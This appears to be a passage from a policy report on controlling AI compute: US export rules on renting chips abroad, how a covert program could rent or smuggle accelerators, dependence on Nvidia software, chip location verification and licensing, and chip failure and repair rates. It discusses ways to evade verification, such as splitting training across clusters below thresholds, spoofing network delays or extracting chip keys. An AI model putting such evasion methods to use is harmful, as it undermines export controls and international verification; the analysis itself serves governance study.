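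The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 reverses the guidance for large rentals. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or other countries under American arms embargoes. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a supplier must obtain details of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not provide those details, the law presumes that the supplier knew.

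The rule also covers chips already in place. If a data centre starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company, this counts as a new transfer and needs a licence, even if the owner had no part in the original sale. Sites already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The Bureau will consider these applications case by case, but it will still refuse most direct sales to Chinese companies by default, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Some rentals could therefore continue with approval.

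Using a foreign subsidiary does not avoid the rule, because the rule depends on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Using a middleman does not avoid it either, because a licence is also required if a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to it.

The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, as long as the supplier reports it. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance. The same accelerators can rank videos or train a language model, so the exemption depends on someone checking how they are used.

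The Bureau also claims that the 2023 rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. It has invited companies that read the rule differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about past deployments "contestable", and the old guidance is an obvious argument against them.

The Biden administration and members of Congress have proposed other measures, none of which is yet in force.

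| Measure | Effect on rentals | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden administration's customer-identity proposal, January 2024 | Cloud providers would have to verify who their foreign customers are | The Commerce Department has not put it into force |
| Remote Access Security Act | The Commerce Department could require licences for remote use of controlled chips | Passed the House in January 2026, but not the Senate |
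| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | Cloud providers could voluntarily report suspected misuse | Introduced in the House |

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). Its chances of becoming law this year look poor. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* does not list it among the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach to the annual defence act. If it has not become law by the time the new Congress meets in January, it must start again.

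The act still matters because the Bureau had lobbied for it, and WilmerHale infers from this that the Bureau thought it needed a change in the law to control remote access. That gives anyone challenging the new rule in court a good starting point. The act might also reach chips inside the United States. The November rule controls exports and transfers abroad, and a chip in Virginia that a Chinese firm uses over the internet has not been exported in the usual sense. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank where Grunewald and Aird worked, supports the bill but describes the Senate version's definition of cloud services as too narrow.

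The rule is already having an effect. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay training of the company's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Lenders have delayed or re-examined four loans worth $7.8 billion for data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026). Nvidia has also said it will not sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

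### What the renter gains and gives up

| | Smuggled chips at home | Rented chips abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the hardware | Brokers, customs and the risk of seizure | The provider buys it openly |
| Firmware, drivers and repairs | No official help from the maker | The provider can use the maker's support |
| Building and electricity | The owner must supply them | The provider supplies them |
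| Who knows the user | Dealers and brokers, sometimes not by name | The provider, its bank and often the chip supplier |
| Data and model parameters | On the owner's machines | On the provider's machines |
| How access can end | The chips fail, or officials seize them | The provider closes the account |

Renting is also far cheaper for a single job. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed when it estimated the cost of training V3, renting 10,000 H100s for 90 days would cost about $43 million. Buying them on the grey market at $50,000 each would cost $500 million. Buying would become cheaper only after nearly three years of constant use, even if electricity and buildings were free.

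The main drawback of renting is loss of control. Tang and Tran point out that providers already meter usage for billing and can adjust or revoke access in real time. A Chinese company with smuggled H100s can keep using them after Washington changes its rules, while one with rented H100s may have a few weeks to move its work. It can keep copies of its models elsewhere, but it would lose the computing power all at once. American officials can also pressure the host country. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may use import restrictions and blacklisting against governments that tolerate evasion.

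### Whether a hidden program could rent

The main attraction of renting for a hidden program is that it would have no chips of its own to find. Inspectors in its country would see no large data centre, and satellite images would show no new substation, because the chips would be in a declared building abroad owned by a lawful company.

Renting computing abroad would also weaken one of the main proposals for enforcing an agreement. Belfield's registry would reveal missing chips, as would tracking the chips themselves, which Scher and Thiergart advise. But rented chips would all be where the registry placed them, so inspectors would have to find out who was using them and for what, which is harder than checking their location.

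The provider knows the name on the account, where the payments come from, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It can often distinguish training from other work without reading any data. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in sync for weeks, with heavy traffic between servers, whereas demand from people using a finished model rises and falls through the day. Some recent accelerators, including the H100, can encrypt what they process so that the server's owner cannot read it. This would hide the model, but not the size or length of the job.

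Splitting the work among several accounts would hide some of this. Tang and Tran report that members of the export-control working group they convened were concerned that if a customer could spread a sensitive job over about ten clusters, officials would have to set the monitoring threshold about ten times lower than the size of job they wanted to catch. Ten clusters of 750 H100s, each right at the November threshold, could together perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, as many as it took to train GPT-4.

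Ten separate clusters cannot do the work of one large cluster, however. To train a model with a trillion parameters, they would have to pool about 2,000 gigabytes of corrections after each training step. Sending these between sites at 10 gigabits a second would take nearly half an hour, while chips within a cluster can exchange them in seconds. Each site could work alone for hours before pooling its results, but this usually wastes some of the computation.

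Much of a developer's other work is easy to split across locations, including small experiments and running many copies of a finished model, such as those that attempt problems for reinforcement learning. Scattered rentals would therefore be more useful to a hidden program for research and for running models than for one very large training run.

Providers would have to compare accounts to find rentals scattered across them. Tang and Tran list signs that could link accounts, including similar job scheduling, similar hours of use, and shared payment or identity details. They warn that this monitoring would fall mostly on lawful customers such as universities and startups. It would also work poorly between rival companies, since each sees only its own accounts. Some members of their working group thought the thresholds could stay narrow in practice, because ordinary research uses orders of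 magnitude less computing than a frontier training run.

A front company would need a believable reason to spend tens of millions of dollars, and would leave records, whether it rented computing or bought chips. Discovery would be worse for a renting program in one respect. If the model was still on the provider's machines, officials could seize it along with the account records and learn exactly how far the program had got.

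### Whether an agreement could close the route

An agreement binding cloud providers would start with an advantage because a few companies own most of the chips. King calculates that the main American cloud companies hold around 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold since 2022, although that total seems to include some buyers that Epoch AI could not identify. If those companies had to verify their customers and report large jobs, the market without those checks would be much smaller.

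The rest of the market is the weak point. ChinaTalk says Chinese use of "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, is the least understood part of the market, and reports hearing of persistent requests from Chinese customers. Tang and Tran expect customers to move to providers in countries with looser rules if governments define remote access differently. The agreement would therefore have to cover the countries that host data centres as well as those that make chips. Malaysia has begun to move in this direction. Its trade minister plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA.

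An agreement that included the host countries would probably stop a hidden program from renting 100,000 accelerators in one place, because customers that large are rare and every provider would know of them. Renting 10,000 would be harder to notice, since that is about a thousandth of the 9 million H100e that King counts as available to rent. A government that controlled its own cloud company could also file false reports about what its customers were doing. Inspectors could then catch it only by examining the data centre's work themselves or hearing from an employee.

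## What is lost without the vendor's firmware, drivers and software?

A company that owns its accelerators, unlike one that rents them, keeps them when a supplier cuts it off. But the chips run on code that the maker writes, updates and partly keeps secret. Nvidia says smuggled servers soon lose their value. Whether that is true depends on which code an operator can copy once and keep using, and which it needs Nvidia to keep supplying.

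### The layers of software

Engineers usually write training programs in PyTorch, a free programming framework. PyTorch uses CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit and libraries for running general programs on its chips, to do the arithmetic. CUDA relies on the driver, the code the host computer uses to operate the accelerator, and the driver relies on firmware, the maker's code that runs on the chip or board.

| Layer | What it does | How an operator gets it | What it must match |
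|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Starts the chip and controls its power and memory | Installed at the factory or bundled with the driver; board updates usually come through the server builder or a support account | The exact chip and board |
| Driver | Connects the chip to the operating system | Free download | The chip generation |
| Fabric Manager | Sets up the fast links inside an eight-chip server | Free download | The driver version, exactly |
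| CUDA toolkit and libraries | Translate programs into work for the chip | Free download | A minimum driver version |
| PyTorch and similar frameworks | Let engineers build and train models | Open source | Particular CUDA versions |
| Nvidia AI Enterprise | Adds tested software versions and access to Nvidia's engineers | Paid contract | Supported hardware |

A new generation of chips needs new versions of almost all the vendor's firmware, drivers and software. CUDA 12.8, released in early 2025, was the first version to fully support Blackwell, and it needs a driver of about the same age. If Fabric Manager and the driver have different version numbers, programs cannot start on an eight-chip H100 server. Operators therefore tend to settle on one combination of versions that works and rarely change it.

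Nvidia cryptographically signs its firmware, and the chip will not run firmware without a valid signature. A skilled team could rewrite parts of PyTorch or the CUDA libraries but could not replace the firmware. Nvidia has published the source code for one part of its driver since 2022, but the firmware remains closed.

### What stops and what goes on working

An installed H100 starts without contacting Nvidia, and neither the ordinary driver nor CUDA needs a licence key. An operator that saved a working set of software before losing access could run it on the same chips until they broke. The set takes up tens of gigabytes, and one copy works for any number of chips. A hidden program could easily get it, since anyone could download the files abroad and carry them home on a drive.

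A few products need continuing permission. Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which divides one accelerator among several virtual machines, must get a licence from a server, and performance drops if it has gone 20 minutes without one. Cloud companies use it to share chips among customers, but a program that gives whole machines to a single training job doesn't need it. Nvidia AI Enterprise has a list price of about $4,500 per chip a year, or $45 million for 10,000 chips, so a buyer without a contract loses Nvidia's help but saves a good deal of money.

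The most immediate loss is fixes for newly found flaws. In September 2024 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in an Nvidia tool that gives packaged programs access to the accelerator. A malicious program could use it to take over the host computer. Nvidia released a repaired version, but an operator without later updates would stay exposed to flaws found afterward. That exposure is serious for a cloud company that runs strangers' programs. A covert AI project would run only its own code and could keep its machines off the internet, so fewer people could exploit such flaws.

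Firmware faults are harder to deal with because only Nvidia can correct them. Engineers can sometimes avoid the setting that triggers a crash, or return to an older driver that works. They can look for the cause using Nvidia's free diagnostic tools and the numbered error codes in the driver's log, many of which Nvidia explains publicly. Nvidia provides its more thorough hardware test mainly through support channels. Without that test, engineers have to move suspect parts between machines until they find the bad one.

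Support for new kinds of model fades more slowly. New versions of PyTorch eventually require a newer CUDA, which requires a newer driver. Lawful customers also lose support for old chips this way. CUDA 13, released in August 2025, dropped the V100, though V100 owners can still use CUDA 12. The V100 came out in 2017, and most companies keep an accelerator in heavy use for less than eight years.

Losing updates matters more early in a chip's life, when its software is improving fastest. Nvidia said in March 2024 that new software had nearly tripled the H100's speed on one language-model benchmark in six months. A buyer who lost access before such an improvement would have to write equivalent software itself or find an open-source version. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, wrote its own communication software for the H800, but few teams have the skill to do this.

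### Operators who lost support

Russia is the closest thing to a natural experiment. Nvidia stopped selling there in March 2022 and closed its Russian office that October. Sber, the country's largest bank, and the internet company Yandex had already built supercomputers from A100s, and both released new large language models in 2023, presumably trained on those machines. Neither company has published how much efficiency it lost, so their experience suggests only that a cut-off operator can keep training models for a year or more.

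Downloads proved hard to withhold. Intel, which makes ordinary processors, blocked Russian users from its driver site in the summer of 2022 but had restored access by early 2023, describing updates as part of its warranty obligations. During the block, copies downloaded in other countries worked just as well.

Chinese holders of smuggled servers are in an easier position than the Russians, because Nvidia has also sold accelerators lawfully in China. The same driver package runs an H20 and an H100, and users can download it without saying which one they own. CNAS lists Nvidia's mature software among the reasons Chinese developers want smuggled chips. High grey-market prices also suggest that buyers expect the machines to keep working.

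No vendor was trying to disable these operators' chips. Nvidia could require an account tied to each chip's serial number to download drivers for a new generation, and a smuggled chip would then be useless until its owner found a copy of the drivers. But one leaked copy would work for every owner. To prevent that, the chip itself would have to check something that an owner cannot copy.

### Proving where a chip is

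Location verification uses the chip's identity and the speed of light. Recent accelerators contain a secret cryptographic key with which they can prove which chip they are. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with its key. The server measures how long the reply took. Since no signal travels faster than light,

maximum distance = 300,000 km a second × round-trip time ÷ 2

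A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds must be within 450 km of it. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 km away, so a chip there would take at least 12.7 milliseconds to reply. Reply times can therefore show that a chip is somewhere it is allowed to be, but not that it is in China, because a congested network also causes delay.

The check is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers, where the upper figure would pay for 500 servers. Researchers have demonstrated a simple version on H100s.

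A check based on signed replies from a chip works only once someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. A smuggler who takes a chip from a warehouse and never connects it will not trigger an alarm at that moment. Investigators will eventually see that a chip that should be replying is not. That would still have helped in the Supermicro case, where the dummy servers that allegedly fooled inspectors could not have signed a reply. Chips can also fail to reply for innocent reasons, such as being in storage, breaking down or belonging to a cluster that its owner isolates from the internet for security. Officials would need a chip registry and people to follow up on chips that stop replying.

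Avellar and Grunewald note that an owner with physical control of a chip could also attack the check by distorting the network delays or compromising a landmark server. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an owner might extract the chip's secret key, which would let another device pose as the chip. They propose recognising each accelerator by small physical differences between chips instead of by a key, and report up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

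Avellar and Grunewald also describe a check that needs no software. Officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to an American embassy or similar office. If a front company has sent a fraction f of its chips away, the chance that n requests catch at least one missing chip is about 1 − (1 − f)^n. Five requests would catch one 97% of the time if half the chips were gone, and 20 requests would catch one 88% of the time if a tenth were gone. The check would also work for older accelerators that lack the right software, if officials knew the serial numbers and could tell a real chip from a relabelled one.

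### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* describes a monitoring service that uses a small program the owner installs on each server. The program sends Nvidia data on temperature, power use and errors, and it can read the machine's settings but not change them. It can also run a daily cryptographic check that each chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. This check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not on Hopper chips such as the H100.

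Nvidia's account of its Fleet Intelligence tool has changed. When Nvidia introduced it in late 2025, it stressed that the service was optional and contained no hardware tracking technology, according to Converge Digest. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware (*Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, which it described as a way to verify the location and identity of its products. The tool covers more than 100,000 accelerators, a small fraction of the millions in use, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

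How well the requirement works depends on what Nvidia can do to a customer that ignores it, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties. The obvious one is withholding future chips, which would matter a great deal to a growing cloud company but very little to a front company that already had the chips it wanted.

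Eastland reports that the Chip Security Act would require a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. In early December it was one of the three chip bills set to be included in the annual defence act, but it was not yet law. Eastland also reports that the three bills changed little in the negotiations.

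The June 2026 version, in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would make only limited demands. It would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to issue its final rule, so a law passed this December would take full effect in late 2027. It would allow periodic on-site audits instead of electronic checks, and it covers only chips designed or marketed for AI data centres, which leaves out gaming cards. It explicitly does not direct the department to require hardware changes, a kill switch (which disables a chip remotely) or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the cost to the government at about $12 million through 2031.

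So even if the Act passes, a diverted chip will keep working. The Act would make diversion quicker to notice, which would hurt a hidden program more than a Chinese company. If officials learned within weeks that 10,000 chips in Malaysia had stopped reporting, they could start looking soon after the shipment. But secret work on rented chips would still pass every location check.

### Chips that need permission to run

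A diverted chip that used offline licensing would need new licences to keep working at full speed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that perform operations only while they hold a valid licence. In the usual design, the chip stores the licensing authority's public key. The authority signs a licence that gives one named chip a set amount of time or computing. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works, and stops or slows when the allowance runs out. The owner can load the licence from a memory stick, so the chip never has to go online.

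Belfield suggests a similar system of periodic approval as part of an agreement among the states that make advanced chips. If a batch went missing, the states would stop approving it, and the chips would become useless to whoever had them. That would remove the main advantage an owner has over a renter. Smugglers could still sell chips with some allowance left, so licences would have to be short.

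Today's accelerators cannot reliably enforce a licence check. Nvidia could add one to new firmware, but owners would have no reason to install that firmware. Chips can include protection against a return to older firmware, and Scher and Thiergart say the H100 appears to have some, though it is probably too weak for this. They conclude that an agreement might need new chips. Major design changes take two to three years, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

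The delay matters because accelerators sold in the meantime would not need a licence. If the world's stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold each year, older chips would make up 40% of it one year after all new chips began to need licences, and 16% after two. If an agreement halted production before any licensed chips were made, their share would stay at 100%. Licensing would therefore constrain a hidden program only if most chips already had the mechanism when the agreement began, or if inspectors collected the old ones. The smuggled accelerators already in China would keep working either way.

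Tampering is a harder problem for licensing than for location checks. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish tamper-evident designs, which let an inspector see that someone has opened the chip, from tamper-respondent ones, which respond automatically, for example by erasing the key the chip needs to start. Tamper-evident seals don't help once a chip has disappeared, because no inspector will look at it. Protection against a hidden program would have to be tamper-respondent and withstand attacks by a government laboratory with many chips to practise on. Existing defences come mostly from smart cards and other low-power devices, and engineers have barely tested them on processors that draw hundreds of watts.

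### The arguments over security and sales

Nvidia objects to remote control on security grounds, under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It compares such features to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for investigators that the US government promoted in 1993. A researcher found a serious flaw in the chip the next year. Anyone who stole or seized a licensing authority's signing key could halt, or threaten to halt, other people's data centres.

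That argument is strong against licensing but much weaker against location checks, because a chip that only signs a reply does not let anyone switch it off. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, makes this point by quoting the clause on kill switches. Location checks do raise privacy questions, since the maker learns where its customers keep their hardware. An agreement could also later build stronger controls on top of them.

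Licensing can also make chips less reliable. If a faulty licensing check wrongly locked each chip once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose one every ten hours, and each loss could interrupt a training run.

Sellers worry most about foreign customers. According to Transformer, Chinese officials questioned the security of Nvidia's chips after the Act appeared, and American industry groups told Congress in July 2025 that tracking could cost too much and still fail. Buyers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Huawei. The June text would let the Commerce Secretary waive the requirements if enough untracked foreign accelerators came onto the market.

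Supporters of tracking reply that it could increase sales. O'Gara and colleagues expect that reliable location checks would let Washington keep allowing sales to third countries that it might otherwise restrict because of smuggling. The November 2026 rule makes this argument more persuasive because it covers Malaysia. A reseller with customers there told Martin that his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. Nvidia and other companies earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but that claim is harder to defend now that Nvidia requires tracking of its own customers.

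### Huawei's software

A buyer can also avoid Nvidia's software by using another maker's chips. Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is CANN, which runs on Huawei's own drivers and firmware and supports its MindSpore framework. An add-on lets PyTorch programs run on Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Programs built from standard PyTorch operations may need few changes, but engineers have to rewrite any code that was written directly in CUDA for speed, then check that the new code is correct and fast enough.

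For years, Chinese developers avoided using Chinese chips if they could. CNAS counted 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 for which the training hardware was known, and only two used Chinese chips. It also cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that called Huawei's software bug-ridden. In August 2025 the same newspaper reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, despite help from Huawei's engineers, because of unstable chips, slow links between them and weaker software.

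Most of the successes come from Huawei. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascends, and a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000. It reported 30% utilisation for the larger model, while DeepSeek's figures imply 39% for V3 on H800s. Outsiders cannot check Huawei's figures, and an anonymous group alleged that year that a smaller Pangu model derived from one of Alibaba's, which Huawei denied. Huawei's engineers also wrote the software and could fix it as they went, so these runs are weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer could do. Meituan's claim to have trained on domestic chips is better evidence, because Meituan is a customer.

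A hidden program run by the Chinese government could ask Huawei for source code, signing keys and engineers, which no other barred buyer could do, and nobody abroad could withdraw them. The program would have to accept lower efficiency, and some Huawei staff would know about it. Programs in other countries would depend on Huawei much as China depends on Nvidia. Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would make its CANN software open source, which would let those programs maintain part of the software themselves, but they would still need Huawei for signed firmware.

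## How fast does a cluster wear out without spare parts and repair?

A saved copy of Nvidia's software will run for as long as the chips do, but some chips will fail. In countries where Nvidia is allowed to sell its accelerators, it usually replaces any that fail within the warranty period, normally three years. A buyer with smuggled chips gets no replacements, so the cluster's lifetime depends on how often chips fail permanently and how many of those a third party can repair. Developers publish a lot about interrupted training runs but very little about permanent chip failures, and several widely quoted chip lifetimes confuse the two.

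### What breaks

Memory causes the most problems in the largest recent runs. Accelerators store extra check bits with their data, which let them correct one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. When a chip finds an error it can't correct, it tries to replace the faulty row of memory with a spare one. If this keeps failing, operators usually replace the whole chip.

Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analysed 855 days of error logs from 848 A40 and A100 accelerators on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. When a chip had an uncorrectable memory error, swapping in a spare row of memory worked about half the time. In other cases the chip shut off the bad memory and stopped only the affected program, so it stayed usable after 71% of these errors.

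Chips also develop faults outside their memory. Recent Nvidia chips contain a small management processor that takes over some of the driver's work. On Delta it failed 2,136 times, and nearly every failure left the chip unusable until someone reset it or rebooted the server. Some of these failures come from firmware bugs, which only Nvidia can fix. A chip can also lose its connection to the server's internal bus, often because a connector is loose or repeated heating and cooling has worn the contacts. The fast links between chips produced 2,987 errors, about two-thirds of which ended the running job.

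Parts of the network between servers also fail. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's report that 0.057% of the links between servers and their switches fail each month. A cluster with 10,000 such links would lose about six a month. Most of these parts are easy to buy, so the operator loses time but no accelerators.

Heat makes failures more likely. The Titan supercomputer ran Nvidia accelerators from 2012 to 2019 in cabinets that drew cold air from the bottom. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of Titan's records, finds that accelerators at the top of a cabinet were less likely to survive than those at the bottom. Temperature also affects speed. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* reports that midday temperature changes shifted output on Meta's Llama 3 cluster by 1% to 2%.

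The most awkward fault is silent data corruption, in which a chip keeps running but produces wrong results. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped to enormous values. Operators can't rely on a chip with this fault for training, and finding it can take days.

### Faults that need a restart and faults that need a part

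Most interruptions do not need a new part. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which covers a Korean cluster of 504 B200s, sorts the driver's error codes by remedy. The table combines its list with the Delta findings.

| Fault | First remedy | When the chip or a part has to go |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error that the chip can isolate | Restart the program | The chip runs out of usable spare memory rows |
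| Management processor stops responding | Reset the chip or reboot the server | Resets stop helping |
| Error on the links between chips | Reset the chip | A connector, board or chip is faulty |
| Chip drops off the bus | Reboot the server | A contact has worn out or the board is dead |
| Silent wrong results | Take the server out and test it | The chip keeps giving wrong answers |

The share of failures that a restart cures varies a lot between studies. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites 22.7% across 19 large production jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 accelerators. The remaining failures did not necessarily need new hardware, because these counts leave out faults cured by a reset.

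The clearest count of replaced parts comes from *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a cluster built from 128 used V100s and used processors and motherboards. The team stress-tested the parts and ran the cluster for a year without support from the maker. Resets fixed 50 of the 58 incidents they recorded. The other eight required replacing five host processors, two network cards and one accelerator. A barred buyer can purchase host processors and network cards openly, so only one of the 58 incidents would have required a part that is hard for it to replace.

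*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report that hardware in its AI clusters failed at a rate of 2% to 5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. The figure covers all hardware, so it isn't a good measure of accelerator failures alone, but it suggests how much work an operator without a service contract would have to take on.

### How often accelerators die for good

The most quoted failure rate comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024. The run used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty accelerators and 72 to the accelerators' memory. Dividing those 220 events by the number of chips and scaling up to a year gives 9%, the same rate as in Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. Shilov multiplies it by three to get 27% over three years, although compounding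 gives 25%.

That calculation counts every interruption as a dead chip. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, and automated systems handled the rest. Some chips probably went for repair afterwards, but Meta did not say how many. So 9% is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate, at least for new chips that skilled staff maintain.

Meta's newer figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 accelerators that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Faults in the accelerators and their memory caused 214 of the 678 interruptions. Assuming eight chips per server, that is equivalent to about 3.3% of the chips causing an interruption each year. Another 122 interruptions involved devices on the server's bus, including some accelerators, and counting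 all of them would raise the rate to 5.2%. Meta credits the improvement partly to its policy of quickly removing malfunctioning chips, so the lower rate may partly reflect chips taken out of service rather than chips lasting longer.

| Evidence | Chips and period | Rate per year | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s, 54 days | 9% | Interruptions blamed on the accelerator or its memory |
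| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000, roughly ten weeks | 3.3% to 5.2% | The same, with and without other bus faults |
| Delta, newer chips | 608 H100s, 146 days | 3.3% | Failed attempts to replace bad memory rows |
| Titan | 19,319 older chips, nearly seven years | at least 3.5% | First serious failure of each chip |
| Cao and colleagues | 128 used V100s, one year | 0.8% | Accelerators replaced |
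| Delta, older chips | 848 A40s and A100s, 855 days | 0.3% | Chips probably replaced after memory errors |

These rates differ by a factor of thirty, partly because they count different things. The Delta figure of 0.3% counts only uncorrectable memory errors. Cao and colleagues saw only one failure, so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to over 4%. An H100 has uncorrectable memory errors about three times as often as an A100, possibly because it has more memory.

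Workload also affects how often chips fail. Meta has swapped accelerators in one of its A100 clusters about three times as often as in another, according to *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an anonymous compilation that is also the source of the newer Delta figure. The compilation was written to estimate how long data centres would last in orbit, where nobody can replace a broken chip, and a hidden program would face almost the same problem. According to the compilation, no source reports the rate of permanent failure directly, so it infers a range of 2.5% to 6%, with a central estimate of 4%.

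Part of its argument for 4% doesn't work. It infers annual losses of 3% to 5% from the fact that operators keep 5% of their chips as spares and replace dead ones within three to five days, but a pool refilled every few days could cover losses many times larger. Meta's newer figures are a better reason to choose about 4%. They come from the largest cluster, and although they include chips that recovered, they leave out chips removed before causing trouble. A range of 1% to 9% a year seems reasonable.

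Some estimates are much shorter, including an unnamed Google architect's reported claim that data-centre accelerators last one to three years. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces this claim to an anonymous social media account quoting what was probably a paid interview. As evidence against it, he cites Google's statement that some of its own processors still run at full load after eight years. He also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Neither company says how many chips it replaced during that time.

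Goedecke also uses Titan, where over 95% of the accelerators in the bottom, best-cooled section of each cabinet survived three years. After six years, over 90% still worked in the lowest positions of that section and over 60% in the highest, which corresponds to annual losses of about 1.7% and 8%. Cooling could therefore matter a lot to an improvised cluster. But Titan also depended on a supply of new parts. It had 18,688 accelerator slots and its records list more than 30,000 chips, so its operators must have installed over 11,000 replacements, many apparently as a precaution.

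### China's repair trade

Around a dozen small companies in China now repair banned Nvidia AI chips, mostly H100s and A100s, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. One firm had fixed gaming cards for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. It says it repairs up to 500 a month and tests them in a room that can hold 256 servers, under conditions like those of a customer's data centre. Another firm can repair up to 200 a month.

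The first firm charges $1,400 to $2,800 per chip and the second about 10% of the chip's original price, both far less than the $50,000 that dealers charged for a smuggled H100 in 2024. The work includes software tests, fan repairs, finding faults on circuit boards and in memory, and replacing broken components. Nvidia cannot legally supply parts for these chips in China, so they presumably come from ordinary electronics suppliers or from boards that are beyond repair.

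Without other spare parts, a workshop can repair only as many chips as dead boards supply parts for. If each dead board supplies the parts to fix k others, then k out of every k + 1 failed chips return to service, which is half when k is 1 and three-quarters when k is 3. This works for components on the circuit board, such as voltage regulators and connectors. It works much less well for the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the manufacturer seals into one package. On a gaming card, by contrast, a workshop can unsolder and replace a single memory chip. Since memory is the leading cause of interruptions at Meta, a small workshop may be unable to repair a large share of failed H100s.

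The two firms can repair a combined 8,400 chips a year. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 450,000 chips were smuggled by the end of 2025. If 4% of those failed each year, about 18,000 would need repair. The other ten or so firms could probably repair the rest, but none has published how many of its repairs succeed or how long they last.

Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia accelerator generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. If that is the median time to failure, between 13% and 29% of chips fail each year, far more than in the data-centre studies. This may overstate the failure rate, because repairers mostly see broken chips and their figure includes small faults such as failed fans. But some of their customers have run smuggled chips around the clock for years, perhaps with poor cooling, so such clusters may also wear out faster than Meta's.

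### A survival model

A simple model combines failure and repair. If a share f of the working chips fails each year and repairers restore a share r of those, the share still working after t years is

working share = (1 − f × (1 − r))^t

The table gives the results for five and ten years.

| Annual failure rate | 5 years, no repair | 5 years, half repaired | 10 years, no repair | 10 years, half repaired |
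|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 98% | 90% | 95% |
| 4% | 82% | 90% | 66% | 82% |
| 9% | 62% | 79% | 39% | 63% |
| 20% | 33% | 59% | 11% | 35% |

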